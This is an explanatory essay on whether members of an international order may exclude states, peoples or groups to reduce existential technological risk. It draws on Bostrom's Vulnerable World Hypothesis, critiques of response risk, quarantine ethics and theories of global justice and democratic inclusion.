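# The ethics of excluding groups from an international order for the sake of survival

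## What does it mean to exclude a group from an international order?

An international order is the set of rules and institutions through which states deal with one another. Today's order includes the United Nations, the world trading system and the treaties on nuclear weapons. Members of such orders have kept others out for many reasons, including religion, rivalry, ideology and broken promises.

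Another reason to exclude a group is survival. Some technologies could let a state, or even a small group, cause a catastrophe that ends civilisation or permanently cripples it. According to the survival argument, the members of an order may exclude a group if including it would make such a catastrophe more likely. Governments have reasoned this way about nuclear weapons, and some people now reason this way about artificial intelligence (AI). The word "exclusion" doesn't specify what the members withhold, from whom, on what grounds or for how long, and whether the reasoning is sound depends on these details.

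### Cooperative orders

*Building a Sustainable International Order*, by Mazarr, Cevallos and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defines an international order as all the rules, norms and institutions that regulate how the main players in world politics deal with one another. *Roundtable XII-12*, by Shifrinson, Ashford and colleagues (2021), discusses a thinner definition by the political scientist Kyle Lascurettes, who describes an order as a pattern of behaviour that keeps a system of states in equilibrium. Neither definition requires that everyone gain, so rules that a conqueror imposes on the conquered would qualify as an order.

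A cooperative order is a narrower thing, a lasting set of rules and institutions through which states or peoples restrain themselves and share benefits. The restraints and benefits usually come together, so a group outside the order may escape the restraints as well as miss out on the benefits. This matters a good deal when the restraints concern a dangerous technology.

A group can also belong to one international order and be excluded from another. At a RAND workshop in January 2016, some participants observed that the economic order had grown since the Cold War to include nearly every state, while the security order still excluded many.

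### Four kinds of exclusion

To exclude is to keep out. Felix (2024), in *A Critique of the Inclusion/Exclusion Dichotomy*, takes this core meaning from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, and argues that the word carries no verdict of its own: prison for human rights abusers and secrecy around military technology are both exclusions, and few people object to either in principle. An order can keep a group out of four different things:

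- a technology, including the materials, equipment and knowledge needed to make or use it;
- the benefits of cooperation, such as trade and medicine;
- voice, meaning a share in making the order's decisions;
- the protection of the rules, for instance the rule that others may not attack you.

South Africa under apartheid lost lawful access to a technology, foreign weapons, but remained a member of the United Nations. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2011) recounts how the UN Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo in 1963 and made it binding in 1977. A proposal to expel the country had failed in 1974, and the Charter's ban on using force against "any state" still covered it.

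Exclusion from the International Coffee Organization is a milder case, in which a state loses benefits. The organization's governing council may exclude a member that breaches the coffee agreement, and that state loses the trade privileges granted by other members. It also loses its vote, so in this case exclusion from benefits and exclusion from decision-making occur together. An order that controlled the supply of a vaccine could similarly withhold doses from an excluded group.

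A group can share in an order's benefits without having a voice in it. Under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a state that never joined may trade listed plants and animals with the parties if its documents match those the parties require of each other. It follows the rules and shares in the trade but has no vote on the rules. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whom Felix quotes, regarded shutting people out of debate and decision-making as the most obvious form of exclusion. A group without a voice is still affected by what others decide. Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (2011), a reply on an international law blog, makes this point about interdependent states, arguing that those outside the cooperation still bear its side effects and have no say in regulating them.

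Exclusion can mean losing the protection of the law, and the clearest example is full outlawry in medieval Iceland. Iceland had courts but no police, and full outlawry was its gravest penalty. The law treated a full outlaw as already dead. Anyone could kill him with impunity, his prosecutor had a duty to do so, and anyone who sheltered him risked outlawry too. The equivalent among states would be a country that others could attack without breaking any rule.

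Some of these exclusions are much more serious than others, and an argument for one does not by itself justify the rest. Even if it is right to deny a government the material for a bomb, it does not follow that its citizens should be denied antibiotics, or that its diplomats should be excluded from negotiations over the rules on bomb material.

### Who is on the outside

The excluded group may be a state, as in the examples of South Africa and the coffee trade. It may instead be a people, meaning a population with a common identity or common institutions. A people may have no state of its own or may live under a government it did not choose. The two are easy to confuse because measures aimed at a state usually affect the people who live there.

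The excluded group may also be a non-state one, such as a company, a sect or a terrorist organisation. Such groups rarely have a seat in an order of states, so members try mainly to keep technology from them.

Finally, an order may exclude individuals for a trait they share, as when a laboratory turns away researchers of a certain nationality or faith. The Charter of the United Nations (1945) commits the organisation to promoting human rights for all "without distinction as to race, sex, language, or religion". That list does not include nationality, and states routinely distinguish between people by nationality.

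### Conduct and identity

Members can exclude a group for what it has done or refuses to do, or for the kind of group it is. Hathaway and Shapiro use the term "outcasting" for the first kind of exclusion, in which a rule-breaker is denied the benefits of cooperation and membership. They argue that international law relies on outcasting far more than on force. CITES ties the penalty unusually closely to conduct. Its parties may recommend a halt to trade with a state that violates the treaty, and they withdraw the recommendation as soon as the state complies.

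A group can be excluded for its identity rather than its conduct. European powers treated the Ottoman Empire as an outsider on religious grounds until the nineteenth century, and the empire could not overcome that objection by keeping its treaties. One way to distinguish the two kinds of exclusion is to ask whether the group could end its exclusion by acting differently while keeping its identity.

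The test is hard to apply in some cases. A monarchy can become a republic, but a rule against monarchies still excludes states for the kind of state they are. Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to "peace-loving states" that accept the Charter's obligations and that the organisation judges able and willing to carry them out. These conditions concern conduct, but existing members decide who meets them.

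In *Orders of Exclusion* (2020), which covers nine episodes over some four centuries, Lascurettes argues that great powers have often used such conditions against rivals. He claims that leading states favoured rules on behaviour, such as a ban on conquest, when they feared a rival's armies, and added membership rules that shut out the rival's ideology when they feared its ideas as well. His reviewers in the roundtable accept part of this. Seva Gunitsky objects that "threat" can be stretched to fit almost any episode, and John Ikenberry objects that leading states also build orders to attract weaker ones. Lascurettes concedes that his explanation fails in places. Even if it is only partly right, it gives some reason to examine membership rules more closely when a dominant power has drafted them.

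Rules on conduct can also apply unequally. Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that countries which contribute a great deal to a regime are less likely to suffer outcasting. Opinio Juris' *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion* (2011), another reply to their article, adds that cultural relations as well as power shape who belongs.

Survival arguments are harder to classify because they usually concern what a group *might* do. Exclusion is still a response to conduct if the prediction is based on the group's record, but if it is based on creed, nationality or form of government, the group is being excluded for its identity, even though others fear what it will do.

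### Temporary and permanent exclusion

Icelandic law had both full and lesser outlawry. Full outlawry was for life, while a lesser outlaw forfeited his property and left the country for three years. A man who did not pay his fine became a lesser outlaw, and a lesser outlaw who stayed in Iceland became a full one.

International bodies more often exclude a state until it meets a condition than for a fixed number of years. Under Article 5 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may suspend a member's rights on the Security Council's recommendation, and the Council may restore them. Article 6 allows a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles to be expelled but includes no procedure for restoring it, so an expelled state would presumably have to apply again. The arms embargo on South Africa lasted until 1994, the year apartheid ended.

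How long an exclusion lasts depends partly on its grounds. An exclusion for conduct can end when the conduct stops, if someone has the authority to end it and is willing to do so, but an exclusion for a trait that people cannot change lasts as long as the rule does.

### Existential technological threats

An existential technological threat is a technology whose use or failure could kill all humans or permanently destroy civilisation's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* illustrates how such a threat might arise by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

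His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes;
- no dependable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where national security is at stake;
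- people and governments have widely varying motives, many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom's threshold for "devastation" is lower than extinction: the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He describes a stricter version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but mostly uses the lower threshold, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. An argument for excluding a group to prevent human extinction therefore needs support beyond his paper.

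The first of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but if one person in a million would use such a weapon and ten million could build one, about ten people would use it. The easier the weapon is to make, the less destructive each one has to be for the total to devastate civilisation. A small nuclear device that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build might not be enough to do that, but a pathogen that took the same effort and could kill billions would be. Bostrom notes that both the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons.

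Type 2a, "safe first strike", concerns powerful actors with an incentive to cause mass destruction. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have survived more or less intact, so each would have had reason to strike before the other. Sorting states into trustworthy and untrustworthy fits this case poorly, because the danger comes from the position a state is in and can arise without unusual motives.

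In Type 2b, "worse global warming", many actors each have reason to do a little harm, and the combined damage is ruinous, though none of them could cause it alone. This might have been the case if emissions on the present scale warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. Excluding a large emitter from a climate agreement would not by itself cut its emissions.

Type 0 is a case of bad luck, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and even well-coordinated actors would choose to use it. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". He thinks this is extremely improbable, but experts do miscalculate. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15.

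The survival argument is strongest in Types 1 and 2a, where keeping a capability from certain actors might prevent its use. Bostrom himself suggests much stronger preventive policing and global governance as remedies.

### The moral theories

Four bodies of moral theory bear on whether such an exclusion could be right.

Consequentialists hold that the right act or institution is the one with the best outcome, counting the interests of everyone it affects. They accept an exclusion if it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh the harm it does, and otherwise reject it.

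Contract theorists hold that rules are just if the parties would agree to them under suitable conditions. Some imagine self-interested parties bargaining for mutual advantage, an approach that may leave out those with little to offer. Others ask what free and equal people could reasonably accept.

In rights-based theories, people have claims that others may not override merely to produce a better overall outcome. Someone defending an exclusion must then show that the group has no right to what it is denied, that it has forfeited that right, or that the stakes are high enough to justify overriding it.

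Cosmopolitans hold that individual people are the ultimate objects of moral concern, whichever state they belong to. Their view is compatible with each of the other three, and they focus on the people living in an excluded state rather than on the state itself.

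## What is the argument that survival requires exclusion?

The survival argument has five premises:

1. A technology could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. A group's access to the technology, or its veto over the rules on it, makes the catastrophe more likely.
3. Excluding the group makes the catastrophe less likely.
4. No less harmful measure would reduce the risk as much.
5. The reduction in risk outweighs the harm to the excluded group.

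The conclusion is that members of the order may exclude the group. Premises 1 to 4 are mainly factual claims, so someone can refute the argument without settling what the members owe the group.

The four kinds of exclusion would reduce the risk in different ways. Denying a group a technology helps if the group cannot get it elsewhere. Denying it a voice stops it from blocking rules that others accept. Withholding trade or medicine pressures it to comply, and removing its protection against attack lets others destroy its laboratories.

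### A state that refuses safeguards

Bostrom describes how one state could endanger everyone. He imagines a biological technology so powerful that a single malicious use could start a pandemic and kill billions of people. Every state would have to stop every attacker on its territory, which might require continuous surveillance of the whole population. In his illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. Monitoring the entire world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of global output.

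Some states might refuse, for instance because their constitutions protect privacy. Bostrom calls such a state a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it is otherwise well governed. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, though he says the danger to other countries would be far greater.

This is a good reason to accept premise 2, but it does not establish premise 3. Bostrom discusses a global institution that could compel the state to adopt the safeguards. Expelling the state would leave its laboratories open and its population unmonitored. Exclusion could help only indirectly, by keeping the technology out of the country or by persuading the government to change its mind.

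Bostrom acknowledges that he says "almost nothing" about the downsides of stronger policing and global governance, and warns readers not to infer that they are minor. Later in the paper he lists several, including that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the downsides, so his argument gives one reason to coerce a defiant state but does not settle whether doing so would be right.

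Giving a group a veto can be as dangerous as giving it access. Bostrom points out that a single holdout can delay an agreement for decades, and that by the time the holdout is ready to join, another state may have changed its mind. During the Cold War all sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. But this example doesn't support exclusion much, because the two superpowers' consent mattered most and nobody could exclude them.

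### An example with numbers

Suppose 400 million of the world's 8 billion people belong to a group that the rest are thinking of excluding. The chance that a technology kills everyone is 2 per cent if they include the group and 1.5 per cent if they exclude it.

Expected deaths are the number of people who would die in the catastrophe multiplied by its probability. Here exclusion reduces expected deaths from 160 million to 120 million. Of the 40 million expected lives saved, two million are in the excluded group, whose members would also die in the catastrophe.

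Exclusion can cost lives too, for example by cutting the group off from medicine. The table shows the net effect in three cases.

| Effect of exclusion | World | Excluded group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls to 1.5%; group loses 1 million lives | 39 million saved | 1 million saved | 38 million saved |
| Risk falls to 1.5%; group loses 5 million lives | 35 million saved | 3 million lost | 38 million saved |
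| Exclusion provokes a race and risk rises to 2.2%; no direct loss of life | 16 million lost | 0.8 million lost | 15.2 million lost |

If exclusion causes 1 million deaths in the group, even the group gains from it. At 2 million deaths, or one in 200 of its members, the group neither gains nor loses. The world as a whole neither gains nor loses at 40 million deaths, or one in ten of the group. Between 2 million and 40 million deaths, exclusion saves lives overall but leaves the group worse off.

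Members may not know in advance whether exclusion will reduce the risk to 1.5 per cent or provoke a race that raises it to 2.2 per cent. If exclusion kills 5 million people in the excluded group either way, it increases expected deaths overall when the chance of a race exceeds 62.5 per cent.

The expected number of lives saved is also an average. In about 199 cases out of 200, exclusion would not change whether the catastrophe happened, but the group would suffer the harms of exclusion in every case.

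### Unreliable probabilities

The risks in a real case have to be estimated. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise using expected values for existential risks, because their probabilities are usually low and very uncertain. They cite three estimates of the risk for the coming century: one in six by the philosopher Toby Ord, more than one in four by Bostrom, and one in two by the astronomer Martin Rees, who includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. They also worry that putting a number on a personal hunch makes it look objective.

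This criticism doesn't refute Premise 1, which is only that a catastrophe is possible. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the world is not vulnerable in the way he describes. People can also know that a measure reduces a risk without knowing how large the risk is, just as they know that locking up a poison makes poisoning less likely.

The size of the reduction is harder to estimate, and premise 5 depends on it. If exclusion reduced the risk in the example from 2 per cent to 1.95 per cent, it would save 4 million expected lives, fewer than the 5 million that might be lost because of it. No existing method can reliably distinguish a reduction of 0.5 percentage points from one of 0.05.

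### Whether exclusion reduces the danger

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be. It might take hundreds of attackers to devastate civilisation, or only one, and if one is enough, the remaining half could still do it.

In the example, if would-be destroyers are as common in the group of 400 million as elsewhere, excluding the group removes only a twentieth of them. By Bostrom's reasoning, that would save roughly a million expected lives at most, not 40 million. To reduce the risk by half a percentage point, members would have to exclude a group that was far more dangerous than its size suggests. A hostile state with a weapons programme might be such a group, unlike a large population containing a few fanatics.

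Keeping a technology from a group may also be impossible. Bostrom thinks restricting materials and equipment works well against some threats, but not when the ingredients are widely available, like the glass, metal and batteries in his imagined bomb. Secrecy does not stop others from making the same discovery. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and Bostrom reports that without spies it would have taken only a year or two longer. Such a delay can still be useful if others use the time to build defences.

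An excluded group may also hide its work. *What if states don't listen?*, an essay from the effective altruism movement, defends restricting the sovereignty of states that refuse to help reduce existential risks. It argues that every existing restriction on technology faces the problem of concealment, and that catching a couple of offenders might deter the others. This assumes that someone can catch them, but inspectors who can enter only member states will learn least about the state outside.

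An excluded group may race to build the technology for itself. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later became Pakistan's prime minister, said that if India built a nuclear bomb, his people would eat grass or leaves to get one too. He was motivated by fear of a rival, not by exclusion from an order, so the case does not prove that exclusion causes races. But it suggests that economic pressure may fail against a government willing to accept this much hardship.

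Members can become reckless as well. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and they carried on after Germany's defeat. Bostrom imagines that they had calculated a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere and killing everyone, and needed ten more years of study to be sure. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway to avoid a German monopoly. If exclusion makes members fear a rival more, they may take greater risks with the technology.

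Withholding benefits can also endanger the members. *What if states don't listen?* points out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, states that ignored the World Health Organization's guidance could still count on its help, because a virus that survived anywhere could spread again. Refusing those states vaccines would have put everyone else at risk.

### Milder measures

The essay distinguishes four reasons a state may fail to reduce an existential risk: it may not understand the problem, lack the money or expertise, think the burden too great, or simply refuse. Information, technical help and better incentives address the first three, so premise 4 is most plausible when a state refuses outright. Even for that case, the essay suggests an independent United Nations unit that could send investigators to any country.

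A group can sometimes benefit from a technology without having it. Bostrom proposes that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. He also suggests tracking dangerous materials and checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories.

The members could also give up the technology along with everyone else. Cremer and Kemp describe American attempts during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies by extending the monsoon. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. This precedent is encouraging, though states would probably find it harder to give up a technology that promised a decisive military advantage.

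Defenders of tougher measures reply that milder ones often fail. Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu between July 2005 and December 2007, 81 per cent of them fatal, and its government barred scientists from sharing samples with international laboratories. *What if states don't listen?* cites this as evidence that voluntary cooperation is not enough. Bostrom adds that targeted measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily. Stronger institutions take years to establish, he argues, and the warning might come only days or hours ahead, so it may be too late to start building them once a danger is visible.

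These are serious objections to relying on goodwill, but they don't show that exclusion would do better. Excluding Indonesia from international work on influenza would not have produced the samples.

Premise 4 also sets a strange standard, because it can be true even when a milder measure is almost as effective. Suppose inspections would reduce the risk in the example to 1.6 per cent without causing any deaths. They would save 32 million expected lives, including 1.6 million in the group. If exclusion caused 5 million deaths in the group, it would save a net 35 million expected lives, but the group would have a net loss of 3 million. Premise 4 would still be true, since inspections reduce the risk by less, yet many people would prefer them. The harm of exclusion should therefore be weighed against what it achieves beyond the best alternative, which here is a further risk reduction of 0.1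 percentage points.

### Harm from the response itself

Cremer and Kemp argue more broadly that responses to existential risk can do great harm and can even increase the risk. They call this "response risk" and repeat the argument in *Democratising Risk* (2024), a later version of their paper published as a book chapter.

Cremer and Kemp draw their main evidence from emergency powers. Governments claim such powers to protect institutions during a crisis, but often use them to weaken those institutions and keep the powers afterwards. Forty-five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which allowed it to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the severity of the disaster. Since human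 extinction is the greatest threat imaginable, they expect it to be used to justify the most extreme measures.

They also think those who would do the excluding are often the source of the danger. Armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states create many of the worst hazards and also run the surveillance systems that others propose as a remedy. Because of nuclear weapons, the United States gave the president alone the power to launch an attack and built up unprecedented military secrecy. In their view, this made the country less democratic without clearly making it safer.

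In a 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that if a state went ahead with a technology that could cause extinction and that no treaty controlled, others should regard the decision itself as an act of aggression. They could then infringe the state's sovereignty before it had attacked anyone. Cremer and Kemp object to basing such drastic recommendations on speculative thought experiments.

Most of this evidence concerns what governments do to people at home, so it applies to international exclusion only by analogy. It also doesn't show that every response makes matters worse, but it does mean that premise 3 must account for any new danger that exclusion creates, including wars, secrecy and the concentration of power among the members.

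Bostrom's partial answer is that a surveillance project begun in a calm period, with safeguards that require several independent parties to approve its use, might prevent a more dangerous one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. The same could be true of exclusion if states agreed on limits in advance.

*What if states don't listen?* also considers the objection that powerful states would enforce restrictions selectively against poor ones. It argues that even selective enforcement may be worthwhile if it prevents a catastrophe. But it doubts that the worst dangers are likely to arise in poor states. If they aren't, enforcing restrictions only against those states would reduce the risk very little.

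### Reducing the number of would-be destroyers

Another option is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise a significant share of such people. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

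Ćirković recommends opposing totalitarianism and deradicalising people, without mass surveillance. He fears that surveillance and preventive policing, which in Bostrom's account might extend to locking people up on slight suspicion, would drive more people to extremism and so seem to require more surveillance. Exclusion could have a similar effect if it impoverished a population or helped a despot blame foreigners for its suffering. Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies and the links between them, so that governments can avoid dangerous lines of research before anyone completes them.

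The evidence for the proposal is weak. A novel can illustrate how someone might become an apocalyptic terrorist, but not how many people do. Bostrom's estimate that halving their number would achieve little is also discouraging. Ćirković accepts that deradicalisation would not reduce the number to zero and values it partly because it buys time. He also defends Bostrom against the charge of encouraging totalitarianism, arguing that the severity of Bostrom's measures is proportional to the threat. He concedes that something like universal surveillance could be necessary in a sufficiently dangerous world.

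### The harm to the excluded

Even if premises 1 to 4 are true, members must still decide whether the reduction in risk outweighs the harm. If they count only total lives, the decision is easy in the example, because exclusion saves 35 million expected lives overall even if the group loses 5 million.

Counting future generations makes exclusion even easier to justify. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1 per cent chance of 10<sup>54</sup> future people. On this assumption, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives, so almost any exclusion that reduced the risk at all would be justified. Cremer and Kemp see this as a reason to distrust such calculations when the probabilities are tiny and uncertain.

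The total of 35 million, which doesn't count future generations, includes a net loss of 3 million lives in the excluded group. Whether a larger gain to other people can justify that loss depends on how much weight the order's members must give to the excluded group's interests, and on whether people in that group have rights that forbid the trade-off whatever the total.

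## Do the interests of an excluded group still count?

An excluded group can make three claims on the members of an international order. The weakest is that members should give its interests some weight, so that a death in the group counts against excluding it. A stronger claim is that they should give those interests equal weight, so that an outsider's death counts as much as a member's. The group can also claim a say in the decision.

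A group's interests can count even if it has no vote, and having a vote does not guarantee that they will. A judge who decides where a young child will live should give the child's interests full weight, even though the child has no vote on the ruling. A small party in a parliament can vote on every bill while the majority ignores its supporters' interests.

Giving the group's interests equal weight does not guarantee its inclusion either. In the earlier example, excluding 400 million of the world's 8 billion people would save more lives overall than inspections, even if it killed 5 million of those excluded. If it killed 10 million, the better choice would depend on how much a life in the group counted.

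| Weight of a life in the group | Expected lives saved by exclusion (weighted) | Expected lives saved by inspections (weighted) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 million | 32 million |
| Half | 34 million | 31.2 million |
| None | 38 million | 30.4 million |

Members would choose inspections here if they counted everyone equally, but would choose exclusion if they valued a life in the group at less than about four-fifths of a life elsewhere.

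### Quarantine

A just quarantine restricts people to protect others, but it still counts the interests of those it restricts in full. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2015, after one woman died in Sella Kafta, a village in Sierra Leone, the authorities confined all 1,000 inhabitants for three weeks. Soldiers and police enforced a curfew that stopped people moving between houses. Any of the villagers might have been exposed, but many may have been healthy. *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* (Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues, 2017) points out that quarantine can endanger healthy people by keeping them close to infected ones.

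They accept such measures if the expected benefits outweigh the burdens, the disease is severe, no less restrictive measure would work, and the restriction is proportionate to the threat. Confining people can meet these conditions for Ebola but not for viral gastroenteritis, even if it were the cheapest way to stop the spread.

Authorities still have duties to the people they confine. Silva and Smith (2015), in *Limiting Rights and Freedoms in the Context of Ebola*, argue that a quarantine is illegitimate if society does not supply food, water and other necessities to those inside it. International human rights principles require governments to use the least restrictive means available. Silva and Smith think this includes a duty to provide necessities, because staying at home is a heavier burden without food.

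The World Health Organization's *Guidance for Managing Ethical Issues in Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2016) has a longer list, which includes medical care, contact with family, help with lost income or damaged crops, a way to appeal, and a prompt end to the restriction once the reason for it has passed. People who pose a comparable risk should face the same restrictions, whatever their ethnicity or religion. Practice can fall well short of this. Giubilini and colleagues cite a survey in Liberia that found many quarantined families received no food supplies during the Ebola outbreak.

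They also argue that a state has the strongest justification for quarantine when people already have a moral duty to submit to it. They base this duty on the principle of easy rescue, which says you should greatly benefit others when you can do so with little sacrifice. Peter Singer's example is a passer-by who can save a drowning child by getting his clothes muddy. A government should therefore keep the burden of quarantine low for those inside, and other countries should help if it can't afford to. By the same reasoning, an order that denied a group a dangerous technology would be easier to justify if it supplied the medicine or electricity the technology would have produced than if it offered nothing.

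Singer's own, more demanding principle requires people to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. This could require an excluded group to accept severe hardship to prevent extinction, but it could also require the order's members to make large sacrifices to relieve that hardship.

In 2014, governments used troops to seal off a large area of West Africa. Silva and Smith observe that basic supplies cannot make up for ruined farms and businesses, and suggest that governments may owe compensation to communities as well as individuals. They also argue that countries that benefit from such measures should help pay for them. Côte d'Ivoire, for example, closed its borders with affected neighbours to protect its own people. *Public health ethics* raises a similar point about COVID-19, when border closures often protected rich countries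 from infections in poorer ones.

International law partly supports the view that an excluded group's interests still count. The International Health Regulations, in the text WHO lists as current since 19 September 2025, give states obligations to each other in health emergencies. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026), the regulations require states to promote equity and solidarity and to facilitate access to relevant health products.

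Exclusion differs from quarantine in ways that make it harder to justify. The villagers of Sella Kafta could expect to go free within weeks, but a ban on a technology may last for generations, and the harm it does grows with time. A quarantined citizen can also make demands of the government that confines her, but an excluded people may have no such relationship with the order's members.

In quarantine ethics, the people under restriction have a limited say. The WHO guidance advises officials to ask communities how to reduce the burden. *COVID-19 and the ethics of quarantine* applies principles from the public health ethicist Ross Upshur to the English plague village of Eyam. His principles go further than the WHO guidance and would involve everyone affected in the whole decision-making process. But involvement does not include the power to block a decision, and a village with Ebola could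 not claim a right to end its own quarantine.

### Equal concern and shared institutions

Few people would deny that a government should give equal weight to the interests of its quarantined citizens. People disagree more about whether the members of an international order must do the same for foreigners.

Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests gives the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. A foreigner's pain matters as much as an equal pain suffered by a neighbour. The political philosophers Thomas Pogge and Charles Beitz defend the cosmopolitan view described earlier. For Pogge, each individual is of concern to everyone, including people in other countries. On this view, members of the order could not dismiss an excluded population's suffering as a matter for its own government.

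Cosmopolitans can accept separate states. *Defending the Plurality of States* (Kleingeld, 2006) discusses Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian in revolutionary Paris who thought that human equality required a single world republic, with nobody outside it. Kleingeld replies that citizenship in a just, democratic state matters to the people who have it, and that separate states are compatible with responsibilities to the rest of humanity.

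Other philosophers tie stronger duties to particular relationships. Thomas Nagel and Michael Blake base them on living under the coercive power of the same state, Andrea Sangiovanni on reciprocity in providing public goods, and David Miller on shared nationality. Their claims mainly concern distributive equality, or how much people have compared with one another. Blake's stronger duty, for instance, is to care about relative deprivation.

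All four accept some duties to people in other countries, such as respecting their basic rights or relieving extreme need. Their theories might allow the members of an order to keep most of the profits from a new technology, but would not allow them to ignore deaths from a blockade on medicine. The disagreement with cosmopolitans therefore matters most when exclusion leaves a group poorer than the members without threatening anyone's life or basic rights.

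### Which ties survive exclusion

If stronger duties depend on relationships, members might hope to escape those duties by ending the relationships. *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (Abizadeh 2007) distinguishes three relationships that could create duties of distributive justice. People may cooperate with each other, the same institutions may profoundly affect their life chances, or the same institutions may coerce them.

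Exclusion damages cooperation, but Abizadeh argues that people can demand fair terms even if they aren't already cooperating on fair terms. Otherwise anyone who treated others unfairly would owe them nothing, which would favour the status quo. On his reading, it is enough that people interact in a way that could become fair cooperation, as they do when they trade. An embargo that ends most trade rarely ends all dealings between the two sides, so members of the order can't assume that it ends their duties to the excluded group.

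An international order still affects the life chances of the groups it excludes, and may affect them even more than before. Abizadeh imagines two societies that have no dealings with each other, although one poisons the other's air and rivers. An embargo similarly affects what people can eat and build, and which diseases their doctors can treat.

Coercion is the most contested of the three. In Blake's account, a state owes concern for relative deprivation to the people it coerces, and it does not coerce outsiders. Abizadeh answers that states use force all the time to keep outsiders from crossing borders. A defender of Blake could say that only coercion under a system of law creates the duty. Abizadeh calls this perverse, because a state could then avoid its duties to foreigners by coercing them without any law.

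He makes a similar objection to Nagel, who holds that the duty arises only when a state coerces people in their own name. A tyrant could avoid the duty by no longer pretending to act on his subjects' behalf. The problem is especially clear when an order denies a group a voice, because under Nagel's condition, silencing the group would also reduce what the members owed it.

Some ways of denying a technology are not coercive. A country that declines to share its own reactor design leaves others free to develop one or buy one elsewhere. If it threatens their suppliers, seizes their shipments or bombs their laboratories, it imposes its will on them and owes them a justification. Coercive denial can therefore create a duty that the country did not have before.

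It is less clear how much this duty requires. Blake holds that different kinds of coercion need different justifications. If the members ban one technology, they might owe the excluded country compensation for the benefits it loses without having to share everything equally. Compensation alone is harder to defend for an embargo that affects most of life in the country.

### Who should have a say

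According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some places benefit and others suffer worse storms, but people abroad have no democratic way to influence him. Robert Goodin, a leading defender of the principle, would give a vote, through representatives, to everyone whose interests a decision might affect. An existential threat affects everyone, so on this view everyone, including people in an excluded group, should have a say in how to control it.

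The all-subjected principle is narrower, giving a say only to the people whom an authority binds or coerces. A group outside an order might have no claim under this principle, even though a catastrophe would kill its members along with everyone else. But Abizadeh argues that border controls coerce foreigners, who should therefore take part in decisions about those controls. Miller replies that coercion forces people to do something specific, whereas a closed border only prevents them from doing one particular thing.

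If Miller is right, intercepting a shipment of uranium prevents a state from using it but does not coerce the state. Threatening to cut off the state's food until it opens its laboratories is coercive even by his definition. The all-subjected principle therefore gives a stronger claim to a group under economic pressure than to one that has only lost access to a technology.

The all-affected principle also applies to what the excluded group does. If its laboratories could start a pandemic, people everywhere have a claim to influence the laboratories' safety rules. A government that invokes the principle to demand a say in the order would find it hard to explain why foreigners should have no say in its research.

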